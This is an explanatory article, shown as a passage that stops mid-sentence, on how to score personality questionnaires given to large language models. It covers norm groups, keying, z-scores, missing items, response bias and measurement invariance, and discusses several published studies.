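# Norms and reference populations for scoring AI personality tests

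## What a trait score means and what it can be compared with

In a personality test, respondents rate how well short statements describe them, and their answers are converted into one number per trait. The best-known tests measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a proneness to anxiety and low mood, and psychologists call its opposite emotional stability. Psychologists wrote these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the scores as profiles of the models.

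A trait score means little by itself. A conscientiousness score of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 is low if nearly every other respondent scores above 4.3. Psychologists therefore compare a score with those of a norm group (or reference population), a set of respondents whose scores serve as the baseline. A person is usually compared with other people, often of similar age. For language models, four kinds of norm group are in use: human adults, other models, simulated respondents (produced by a model answering as some described person), and the model's own earlier versions. The same answers can be high relative to one group and low relative to another, so a score is nearly impossible to interpret unless the norm group is named.

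A trait score can be meaningful even if the model doesn't have a personality in the sense that a person does. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires and treated the scores as regularities in the output, without claiming that they reflect an inner life.

### From answers to a raw score

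The experimenter puts each statement on the test, called an item, into a prompt with a rating scale and an instruction to reply with one option and nothing else. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, offered five options, from A for "very accurate" to E for "very inaccurate", and converted the letters into the numbers 5 to 1.

Agreement does not always signal more of the trait. "I pay attention to details" is a forward-keyed item for conscientiousness. "I shirk my duties" is reverse-keyed, so the scorer flips the answer, which on a five-point scale means subtracting it from 6. Here is a four-item scale with invented answers:

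| Item | Keying | Model's average answer | After keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| I pay attention to details | forward | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| I follow a schedule | forward | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| I leave my belongings around | reverse | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| I shirk my duties | reverse | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The mean of the last column, 4.2, is the raw score. A scorer who forgets to flip the reverse-keyed items gets 3.2 from the same answers. Some questionnaires add the items up and others average them, so a mean can't be compared directly with norms reported as sums. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain library of test items, warns in *Information about Norms and Data Sets* that this difference has confused users of one popular data set.

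The table shows average answers because a language model samples its output, so it can answer the same question with a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put every item to every model 30 times, each in a fresh conversation, and took the mean. Shao and colleagues ran their battery five times in English and five times in Chinese, also with one item per request, so that no answer could influence the next.

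Some items have no stable equivalent for an AI, such as the one about leaving belongings around, since a model has no belongings. Shao and colleagues let the model reply "N/A" to such items, resubmitted them for up to five attempts in total, and averaged the valid answers that remained. Even so, 22% of the conscientiousness items and 27% of the emotional stability items stayed unanswered. Models that skip different items are in effect scored on slightly different tests. In the example above, dropping the belongings item lowers the raw score from 4.2 to 4.07.

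The instruction at the top of the prompt also affects what a score means. Shao and colleagues told the model to answer as the AI system it is and not to role-play. Other researchers tell the model that it is a human filling in a questionnaire. Scores from the two prompts measure different things, even if every item matches.

### Norms, z-scores, T-scores and percentiles

The norms for a scale are the mean, spread and percentiles of the norm group's scores. Suppose a norm group averages 3.6 on the conscientiousness scale with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures again). The model's 4.2 then converts as follows.

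- **z-score**, the distance from the group's mean in standard deviations: (4.2 − 3.6) / 0.5 = 1.2.
- **T-score**, the z-score rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10: 50 + 10 × 1.2 = 62.
- **Percentile**, the share of the norm group that scores lower: about 88%, if the group's scores follow a bell curve.

If the norm group instead has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same answers still score 4.2, but that score becomes a z-score of −1, a T-score of 40 and the 16th percentile.

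Scores often don't follow the bell curve that the percentile conversion assumes, because scores on a five-point scale tend to bunch towards one end. The safe method is then to count how many members of the norm group actually scored lower. Some test manuals instead use T-scores computed after reshaping the raw scores into a bell curve. On a skewed scale, these "normalised" T-scores can differ a good deal from ordinary ones, mostly among high scorers, so whoever reports a T-score should state which kind it is.

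The cutoff for an unusual score is a convention. IPIP suggests calling scores within half a standard deviation of the mean "average", which is a T-score of 45 to 55. On a bell curve, this band covers about 38% of people, with 31% on each side. *MindShift* (2025) uses the same band for language models but takes its norms from a population of models, on the ground that human and model averages are too far apart. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, reported the scores of two early models, BERT and GPT-2, as percentiles among roughly 1,015,000 people. A 60 in one paper can't be compared with a 60 in the other, because the first is relative to models and the second to people.

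IPIP itself publishes no norms. On its norms page, it advises users to be very wary of "canned" norms, because a tester can hardly ever show that the people being tested are a representative sample of the population the norms describe. It recommends local norms instead, such as the mean and standard deviation of a class when the people tested are students in it. Though sensible for students, this advice is hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious peer group. Even a comparison with humans depends on which humans are chosen. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) draws on 18,591 people and still has separate tables for ages 14–17, 18–25 and over 30.

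### Four baselines and one fixed target

Z-scores, T-scores and percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning that they show where a score falls among the scores of a group. A criterion-referenced score is instead compared with a fixed standard, regardless of how others score. A driving test is criterion-referenced, so if all the candidates drive badly, they all fail.

The natural fixed standard for a language model is the developer's written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave. If a specification requires the model to correct users' factual errors, and the tester sets the passing score at 99 corrections per 100 errors, a model that corrects 90 fails even if it is at the 50th percentile of models on sale.

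| Baseline | Where the comparison scores come from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | People who took the same questionnaire | How does the model differ from people? |
| Other models (a model pool) | Language models tested in the same way | How does it differ from rival products? |
| Simulated respondents (pseudo-respondents) | A model told to answer as many different described persons | How does its default character differ from the characters it can play? |
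| Its own earlier versions | Previous releases under the same test | How does it differ from what it was before? |
| Written specification (no norm group) | A target that the developer or tester fixes in advance | Does it behave as its developer intended? |

The baselines differ in spread as well as in average, and a z-score divides by the spread. If a trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 among people and 0.2 among a pool of models, a score 0.3 points from the baseline's average is half a standard deviation away when the baseline is people and one and a half when it is the pool. The worked example on agreeableness shows this effect with real answers.

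Using a specification as a fixed target also has problems. Specifications are written in sentences and don't give target scores, such as 4.1 for agreeableness. A tester has to turn those sentences into items and choose a pass mark, and another tester could choose differently. A model's self-report can also differ from its behavior. Contreras compared 25 models' self-reports with human raters' judgements of their replies, and the correlation averaged .09 across five traits. Meeting a specification on self-report alone is therefore very weak evidence that a model behaves as the specification requires.

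### A midpoint is not an average person

Because collecting norms takes work, it is tempting to use the middle of the answer scale instead, as Chittem and colleagues did. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash 163 IPIP items covering sixteen traits. They wrote that they used no specific norm dataset. For context, they cited earlier literature for human averages near 3 on a five-point scale, with variances of 0.8 to 1.2. They concluded that the models' scores are distributed similarly, and took this as further proof of human-like behaviour.

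The resemblance is weak. The models' means run from 1.10 (Claude on emotionality) to 5.00 (Gemini on emotional stability), and only 15 of the 48 lie within half a point of 3. The variances cannot be compared with those in a human norm table, which measure how much trait scores differ between people. Chittem and colleagues computed the variance between items, which is how much one model's answers differ from question to question within a trait. If every person in a town answers 5, 3 and 1 to the same three items, the variance between items is 2.67 and the variance between people is zero.

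The more basic trouble is with the 3. It is the middle of the answer options and so a property of the form. Where people land on the form depends on how somebody worded the items. Nearly everyone agrees at least a little that they sympathise with others, so on a scale made of such statements the average person sits well above 3. Hardly anyone agrees that they enjoy hurting people, and there the average person sits near the floor. Strengthen the wording and the average drops, with the same people answering. (A respondent that picks "very accurate" for everything, out of pure response bias, also scores exactly 3 wherever forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items balance.)

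Chittem and colleagues' results illustrate this, though the paper does not present them that way. They measured the same sixteen traits in the same models with a second questionnaire, which asked fifteen "How often do you..." questions per trait in a prompt that named and defined the trait. Gemini's anxiety score rose from 1.70 to 3.80, and Claude's distrust score from 1.50 to 3.80. Judged against the scale's midpoint, Gemini is calm on the first form and anxious on the second. More likely, the second form draws higher answers on these traits, and a norm group that had taken both forms would show how much higher.

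A scale's midpoint is still a valid reference for describing whether answers fall above or below it. Shao and colleagues report midpoint-centred profiles for this purpose. They make their comparison with people separately, using z-scores calculated against respondents who had answered the same fifty items.

### Why rescaled traits cannot be ranked

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models eleven inventories in Russian, from the Big Five to clinical checklists for anxiety and depression. Because the inventories use different ranges, they rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 100:

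new score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They then ranked the traits within each model and charted each model's top five. They report high neuroticism in almost all the models.

The rescaled score depends heavily on the minimum and maximum, which the paper does not define. They could be the lowest and highest scores the questionnaire allows, or the lowest and highest in the data. If models score between 4 and 9 on 24 yes/no questions, a model with a score of 8 gets 33 under the first definition and 80 under the second. Shao and colleagues, who also rescale, list the theoretical range of every instrument and state that they use it instead of the sample's extremes.

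For the 16PF, a questionnaire with sixteen traits, Fedorinina and colleagues probably rescaled scores using the lowest and highest possible scores rather than the observed ones. The model they call GPT-6-Luna has 90.74 for emotional stability and 74.07 for sensitivity, which are 49/54 and 40/54 as percentages. Six runs on a ten-point scale could produce these figures if 1 were mapped to 0 and 10 to 100, and they planned six runs for this model, three at each of two settings of temperature, which controls randomness. This is inferred from arithmetic, however, and observed scores that happened to include both 1 and 10 would give the same figures. Ten-point 16PF scores are normally "stens", which test publishers compute from human norms, so if this inference is right, the ranking would mix scores that already incorporate human norms with scores that don't.

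Even if the bounds were settled, the ranking would be misleading. Suppose a model scores 70 for agreeableness and 50 for neuroticism, both rescaled by the possible bounds. Suppose people average 75 on agreeableness with a standard deviation of 12.5, and 30 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of 10. The ranking puts agreeableness first, but the z-scores are −0.4 for agreeableness and +2.0 for neuroticism. Compared with people, the model's agreeableness is unremarkable, and its high neuroticism is the finding to report. Rescaling by fixed bounds keeps the order of respondents on each scale but adds no information about what is typical on it, which is needed to compare scores on two scales.

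The effect also appears between papers. Warmth has one of the lowest average scores in Fedorinina and colleagues' 16PF results, at 39 out of 100. Chittem and colleagues found it among the highest of their sixteen traits, at 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5. The models, items, language and prompt all differ, and without a shared norm group nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

The neuroticism finding rests on a single inventory, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, and most of the other evidence conflicts with it. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reports low average neuroticism on all of its tests. Shao and colleagues found that the models generally scored higher than people on emotional stability. Fedorinina and colleagues also gave the tests to 15 volunteers and the chatbots they normally use, and the chatbots scored lower than their users on anxiety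 and depression.

The prompt may explain part of this, since it begins by telling the model that it is a human taking a psychological questionnaire. Fedorinina and colleagues conclude from the models' explanations of their answers that the models tend to construct an "average" psychological profile. An imitation of an average person should have average neuroticism, which could still rank first in a list where many of the other entries are symptoms most people lack. This is a conjecture, but human norms for the Russian-language Eysenck inventory would help considerably in testing it.

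The missing norms also weaken the paper's evidence that models resemble their users. For each volunteer, Fedorinina and colleagues correlated the person's scores with the chatbot's across 40 scales and found correlations between .44 and .88. But most respondents, human or not, score low on a checklist of psychiatric symptoms and much higher on openness, so two strangers' profiles would correlate too. Subtracting each scale's norm mean first would remove this shared pattern. An easier check is to pair each volunteer with someone else's chatbot and see how far the correlation falls, but Fedorinina and colleagues report correlations only for the matched pairs.

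## Scoring a model against human adults

Most readers who hear that a model is "highly conscientious" will take this to mean that it is more conscientious than most people. To check such a claim, a tester needs human answers to the same test and has to work through five steps:

1. Choose a data set of human answers, preferably one that has each person's answer to each item.
2. Give the model the same items with the same answer options, and apply the same keying to both sets of answers.
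3. Clean the human data by removing repeat submissions, incomplete records and people who clicked through without reading.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on each trait, and keep the sorted scores for percentiles.
5. Convert the model's raw score into a z-score or a percentile.

Keying errors are easiest to make on neuroticism, because some tests report its opposite, emotional stability. IPIP advises against using an older file of 19,719 respondents partly because its labels come from a different test and leave the direction of this trait unclear. Suppose people average 3.3 on emotional stability, which is the same as 2.7 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of 0.8 (invented figures). A model that scores 4.2 on emotional stability has a z-score of 1.1. If the tester mistakes the 2.7 for the emotional stability mean, the z-score becomes 1.9, which is also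 plausible, so the error is easy to miss.

A model's percentile depends on how ties are counted. A person's average over ten five-point items can take only 41 values, so in a large sample thousands of people can have the same score as the model. If 80% of people score lower than the model and another 6% score the same, its percentile is 80 if ties are excluded and 86 if they are included.

### Nine models and 603,322 people

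Shao and colleagues applied these steps to a 50-item IPIP test of the Big Five. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. The human answers came from OpenPsychometrics (2018), a website that collected over a million records through an interactive personality test between 2016 and 2018. IPIP is not officially linked to the site and tells readers to use the site's data at their own risk, but it recommends this file over the older one because it is correctly labeled and well documented.

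Shao and colleagues kept a record only if it was the single submission from its internet address and had a valid answer to all 50 items. This left 603,322 of 1,015,341 records (59%). The first rule removes people who took the test repeatedly, but it probably also removes many who took it once in a home or school where someone else took it too. Shao and colleagues set no minimum response time, although the file records response times, so someone who clicked "neutral" fifty times stays in the norm group. Many such people would pull the human averages towards 3 and make a model that scores 4.5 look more unusual than it is.

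For each trait, Shao and colleagues averaged a model's ten runs, English and Chinese together, and converted the average to a z-score using the human mean and standard deviation. They also give a 95% reference range, which covers the middle 95% of individual people's scores, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. This range is easy to confuse with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely a study has estimated the average. With 603,322 people and a standard deviation of 0.7, the confidence interval would extend less than 0.002 points on either side of the mean, so a tester who mistook it for the normal range would call almost everybody abnormal.

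The models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness (which this test calls intellect or imagination), and their scores on these four traits were less spread out. The models' and people's scores overlapped most on extraversion. The z-scores were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, and varied from model to model. Shao and colleagues chart each model's z-scores but don't print the values, so getting an exact figure means recomputing it from the answers they released.

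The order of the traits may partly reflect the ceiling of the answer scale, since no score can exceed 5. To use invented figures again, if people average 3.9 on a trait with a standard deviation of 0.6, a model that scores 5 has a z-score of only 1.8. If they average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same score gives a z-score of 2.4. When people rate themselves highly on a trait, a model can't score far above them. Before concluding that models differ from people more on one trait than on another, a tester should work out the highest z-score that each scale allows.

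The finding that model scores vary less than human scores is also weaker than the sample size suggests. The human spread comes from 603,322 people, but the model spread comes from nine models, including two each from three developers. The two Claude models had nearly identical profiles. A different set of nine models could easily show more or less variation.

### Skipped items and mixed languages

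The people almost certainly did not have the "N/A" option that the models had. *Big Five Personality Test*, which describes an earlier data set that the same site collected in 2012, lists only the answers 1 to 5 and a 0 for a missed item. In any case, Shao and colleagues removed everyone who had left an item blank, so each person in the norm group answered all 50 items, even any that fitted them badly. Models stayed in the comparison even with items unanswered.

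Models left 25% of the extraversion items, 27% of the emotional stability items and 22% of the conscientiousness items unanswered. The rate for the whole test was 18%, which implies an average of about 7% for agreeableness and openness. The two traits with the largest z-scores are among the three with the most missing answers.

Missing answers distort a model's z-score if people average higher or lower on the skipped items than on the rest. Suppose half the emotional stability items concern moods, and people average 2.8 on those and 3.6 on the others, or 3.2 overall. A model skips the mood items and averages 4 on the rest. With a standard deviation of 0.8, its z-score is 1.0 when compared with people's overall average, but 0.5 when compared with their average on the items it answered.

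Recomputing the human mean and standard deviation for each model, using only the items that model answered, fixes this. The standard deviation has to change too, because an average over five items usually varies more between people than an average over ten. OpenPsychometrics released answers to individual items, so the calculation is easy. Shao and colleagues used the same human mean and standard deviation per trait for all nine models, so their z-scores don't include this correction.

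Without the correction, it is also risky to compare two models' z-scores with each other. Across all seven of Shao and colleagues' questionnaires, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 2% of the items unanswered and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38%. The wording of the prompt matters too. When Shao and colleagues repeated the tests about ten weeks later with a slightly reworded prompt, the unanswered share changed more on the Big Five test than on any of the others. (The developers may also have updated the models in the meantime.)

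The people and the models also differed in test language. The people answered in English, according to OpenPsychometrics, whereas half the model runs were in Chinese. Shao and colleagues found that the models tended to score lower in Chinese than in English on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, and higher on extraversion. Averaging the two languages therefore understates how far the models' English answers lie above the English-language norms on the first three traits. An English-only z-score would be a better match, but it would rest on fewer answers because every model skipped more items in English. Kimi-K2, for example, skipped 34% of the whole battery in English and 6% in Chinese.

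Answers given in Chinese need to be scored against Chinese norms. IPIP lists a Chinese translation of the 50 items, made by a researcher in Taiwan for a study of hospitality employees. It also lists a Mandarin version of a 120-item test, and the translators of that version provide norms from Chinese samples. A tester scoring a model in Chinese could switch to the longer test.

Shao and colleagues treat their comparison as descriptive and do not assume measurement invariance, the condition that equal scores mean equal trait levels in people and in models.

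### Fitting model scores to the human distribution

*ActTraitBench* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with their decisions in test situations. A judge scores the decisions, and the benchmark converts these scores to the scale of the BFI-2, another Big Five questionnaire, by matching their percentiles to those of human BFI-2 scores. For example, if 20% of the judge's scores are below a given score and 50% are at or below it, the converted score is the average of the human scores between the 20th and 50th percentiles.

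The converted scores look like human questionnaire scores, but they can show a real difference between models and people only if the judge obtained the percentiles by scoring people's decisions. If it scored the models' own decisions, the conversion forces the models' scores into the human distribution. The middle model would then score as an average person even if every model were kinder than every person. Readers should check whose decisions were used before treating "human-calibrated" scores as norms.

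### Which people

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses IPIP answers from one million people in 223 countries and regions, very likely the same OpenPsychometrics file, and calls them a "representative reference" for real-world personality distributions. The data doesn't support that description, because the respondents came across an English-language personality test online and chose to take it. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from who volunteers. If curious people are more likely to take personality tests, a million volunteers will overestimate average openness as badly as a thousand would. Hu and colleagues select simulated people whose answers match this distribution, so their simulated population has the same bias.

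The other human baselines in this literature have a similar origin. The psychologist John Johnson gathered answers to two longer IPIP tests online. *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) lists 619,150 cases for the 120-item version alone. Twomey and Johnson built their norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland from this collection, so those norms describe British and Irish volunteers.

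In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that has read a Facebook user's posts can fill in a questionnaire as that user would. They took their human baseline from a trait distribution that the psychologist Sanjay Srivastava had published, again from internet volunteers. A model that predicts someone's answers no better than a random draw from the population has learned nothing about that person. The choice of population matters here too, because a badly matched one makes the baseline too easy to beat.

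To get a representative sample, researchers would have to draw names at random from a population register or address list and persuade those people to answer, including the ones who would never look for a personality test, which is expensive. A cheaper, partial remedy is to compute norms for each age and sex group among the volunteers and weight each group by its share of the census. This corrects for having too many young people in the sample, but not for having too many people who are curious about personality tests. It also requires data on age and sex, and OpenPsychometrics lists neither among its metadata, which include response times, screen dimensions and geographic information. Without ages, a tester can't confirm that the respondents are adults. Johnson's data include ages, and Twomey and Johnson's youngest table is for 14- to 17-year-olds. Their tables are for a 300-item test, however,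 so a tester who uses them has to give the model all 300 items.

Psychologists compare people within subgroups because average scores differ between groups. IPIP suggests comparing a person with others of the same sex and within a particular age range. *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms* gives the example of depressive symptoms, which men under-report compared with women, so the sexes need separate norms. A model has no age or sex, so these traits can't be used to choose a subgroup for it.

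The choice of norm group still changes the result. Switching to a subgroup whose mean is 0.2 points higher lowers the z-score by 0.4 if the standard deviation is 0.5. A z-score of 0.7 becomes 0.3, and under IPIP's half-a-standard-deviation convention the label changes from "high" to "average". Real norm groups can differ by more than that: on one personality test, norms from sales jobs and norms from trucking jobs gave T-scores that were 7.3 points apart on average, or about 0.7 standard deviations, for the same answers.

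Self-rating bias can also distort country norms. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) analysed trait averages from the United States and Japan and found a strong halo bias in the American answers, meaning that respondents rated themselves favourably on all traits. After correction for this bias, the Japanese respondents were more conscientious, extraverted and open than the Americans, and less neurotic and less agreeable. If that analysis is right, part of the gap between a model and the American average reflects how generously Americans rate themselves. A model could look only moderately conscientious next to Americans because the people in the norm group overrated their own conscientiousness.

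Norms also go out of date. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* calls for the immediate withdrawal of the US norms for a 344-item clinical test from 1991, arguing that they lead to misdiagnosis. The OpenPsychometrics answers are eight to ten years old. Nobody has shown that Big Five averages have changed enough in that time to matter here, but a tester should at least report the collection dates next to the z-score.

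The best human comparison group depends on the decision the score will inform. A company considering replacing part of its support team with a chatbot could give the same 50 items to its support staff. A developer who worries that a model is much more agreeable than its users could test a random sample of those users. For either purpose, a few hundred well-chosen people would be a better comparison group than a million volunteers. Their scores would be the nearest equivalent of the local norms that IPIP recommends for a class of students.

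### Whom a respondent compares itself with

Scoring against norms requires that a 4 from one respondent mean roughly the same as a 4 from another. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, argued that this is often untrue because people rate themselves against those around them. They called this the reference-group effect and used height as an example. Suppose men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another. A man of 5'9" in the first country will feel a little tall and a man of 5'11" in the second will feel a little short, so the shorter man will give himself a higher rating on "I am tall".

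To test the idea, Heine and colleagues recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, since both groups knew both cultures. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on independence and interdependence (roughly, how far people see themselves as separate from their groups or as part of them). They answered it three times: once as written, once with "Compared to most Japanese" in front of each statement, and once with "Compared to most North Americans".

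| Comparison in the question | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| People of the other culture | Canadians higher, by a wider margin | Japanese higher |
| People of their own culture | No difference | Canadians higher |

The same people thus gave three different pictures of the two cultures. Because the "Compared to most Japanese" version could have merely elicited stereotypes about the Japanese, Heine and colleagues also looked at earlier questionnaires that named no comparison group. Within Canada, where people presumably compare themselves with other Canadians, those of Asian descent scored higher on interdependence and lower on independence than those of European descent, as the researchers expected. Between the two countries, the difference in interdependence was reversed, with Canadians scoring higher than Japanese.

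*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* questions whether the effect is a general problem. It tested the effect on social status, using two large international surveys. If people judge their status only against their compatriots, average self-rated status should be unrelated to national wealth, but respondents in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. This rules out the extreme version of the effect, at least for status. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which people compare themselves partly with compatriots and the differences between countries shrink but don't disappear.

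Status may also be a poor guide to personality, because people can see on television how the rich live elsewhere, but few know how tidy the average person is in another country. A more relevant paper, *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, correlated behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness with several national measures of the trait. The predictors correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character but not with self-reports. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between groups that have different points of comparison. It doesn't prove that self-reports are wrong, because perceptions of a country may simply follow its visible wealth and order.

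We don't know whom a language model compares itself with when it rates its own personality. Shao and colleagues asked each model for its "usual stable tendencies" without saying whom to compare itself with. The model might rate itself relative to people, since people wrote most of its training text, or relative to other AI systems. It might also make no comparison and give whatever answer fits its developer's description of a good assistant.

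These possibilities lead to different z-scores. Suppose a model stays calmer than nearly all people but is typical of AI systems. It should choose 5 on most emotional stability items if it rates itself against people, and 3 if it rates itself against AI systems. With a human mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the z-score is 2.4 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Comparison with other AI systems would therefore tend to hide a difference between models and people, so it is unlikely to explain the high scores that Shao and colleagues found. If it played any part, the real gap is probably larger than the one they measured. The third possibility casts more doubt on their result, because a model that recites the description of a good assistant would score high however it behaves.

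Heine and colleagues' design would work on models with almost no changes. A tester could run the questionnaire as written, then with "Compared to most adults" before each item, then with "Compared to most AI models". If the three sets of scores are close, the point of comparison matters little for that model. If they differ, the version that names adults is the one to compare with human norms, and the differences show how much the original z-score depended on an unspecified comparison.

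## Checking whether human and model scores share a scale

To say that a model is more agreeable than 88% of people is to assume measurement invariance, which psychologists test for before they compare, say, speakers of two languages. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition. Among respondents with the same trait level, the distribution of answers must not depend on which group they belong to:

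F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait level and g for the group.

A human percentile for a model is wrong if human and model scores don't share a scale. Suppose a person and a model are equally agreeable, but the model scores half a point higher because it tends to agree with whatever it reads. If the person is at the human average and the human standard deviation is 0.7, the half point moves the model from the 50th percentile to the 76th. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the extra half point comes from greater agreeableness or from the tendency to agree with whatever it reads.

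Invariance comes in degrees. Psychologists usually model an answer as an intercept (the answer expected at a baseline trait level), plus the trait level times a loading (how steeply the answer rises with the trait), plus noise. Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing a model's score with human norms requires scalar invariance, because a higher intercept in one group raises that group's scores even when the groups don't differ in the trait.

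### Splitting answers into trait and bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) devised a check for response bias that needs only forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", but a respondent with a strong bias towards agreement agrees with both.

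The check starts from an equation for a single answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

The midpoint of the answer scale is m, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The respondent's trait level is θ and their bias is b. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The answers are raw, before the scorer flips those to reverse-keyed items.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves two means per respondent:

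- forward mean: F = θ + b
- raw reverse mean: R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two means and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting R from F therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

- trait estimate: θ = m + (F − R) / 2
- bias estimate: b = (F + R) / 2 − m

To find out why respondents differ from one another, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and ρ is positive. Assume that trait and bias are independent, and leave out the noise. F and R then both have a variance of var(θ) + var(b), and their covariance is var(b) − var(θ). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

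ρ = (var(b) − var(θ)) / (var(b) + var(θ))

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the bias share, the fraction of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2 = var(b) / (var(θ) + var(b))

A correlation ρ of −1 means that bias accounts for none of the differences between respondents, 0 means it accounts for half, and +1 means it accounts for all of them. Noise pulls ρ towards zero, and so the share due to bias towards one half, but the effect is negligible on a test with dozens of items per trait.

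### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five test on which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. The human answers came from John Johnson's online volunteers. The model answers came from 46 open-source models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary models, all trained to follow instructions. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a separate conversation, with the same wording that people had seen.

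| Trait | Forward-reverse correlation, models | Forward-reverse correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

The correlations for models and people have opposite signs on every trait. Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

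Part of this comes from five models, most of them small, that each gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, which still puts the bias share above three quarters. Reverse-keyed items often contain negations, which language models handle unreliably, but this doesn't explain the result. The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negations.

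The ten proprietary models, which matter most to anyone testing a commercial chatbot, were three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Their correlations were also positive, though weaker than those of the open-source models, and ten respondents are too few for a firm estimate. Their biases were smaller than the open-source models' biases, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. The typical size of their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Comparing them with the median person makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because one person's estimated bias includes a good deal of random noise. The proprietary models were consistently more biased than the average human respondent, whose noise has largely cancelled out.

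The bias share is a share of the differences between models, so it doesn't mean that 81% of any one model's score is bias. If training has made all models about equally agreeable, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the trait and 0.2 on the bias, their bias share is 80%. People with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the trait and 0.28 on the bias have a share of only 14%, although their biases are larger. A high share can therefore arise because the models are similar on the trait. This is a serious problem for ranking models, but a comparison with people depends more on the size of the tested model's own bias, which a tester can estimate from F and R.

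The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models in this panel lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Developers train chatbots to please users, which could plausibly make them agree too readily, but this would not explain why some lean towards disagreement. Each model's bias is fairly stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

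### One set of answers, two z-scores

Suppose a model takes an agreeableness scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Its mean raw score is 4.6 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it agrees with most of the kind statements and, more mildly, with the unkind ones.

- trait estimate: 3 + (4.6 − 3.4) / 2 = 3.6
- bias estimate: (4.6 + 3.4) / 2 − 3 = 1.0

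Suppose people average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, whichever half of the items the tester scores. (These figures are realistic. For people on another Big Five test, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists a mean agreeableness of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72.)

| Items scored | Model's score | z-score | Percentile on a bell curve |
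|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 4.6 | +1.3 | 90 |
| Reverse-keyed only, flipped | 2.6 | −1.6 | 6 |
| Both | 3.6 | −0.1 | 44 |

Even with correct arithmetic, a tester would report that the model is unusually agreeable if the questionnaire is forward-keyed and unusually disagreeable if it is reverse-keyed.

The last row also contains the best reply to Meyer and colleagues. On a balanced scale, the ordinary raw score is the same as the trait estimate, so the bias has already cancelled out. In general, if a fraction p of the items is reverse-keyed, the raw score under their equation is

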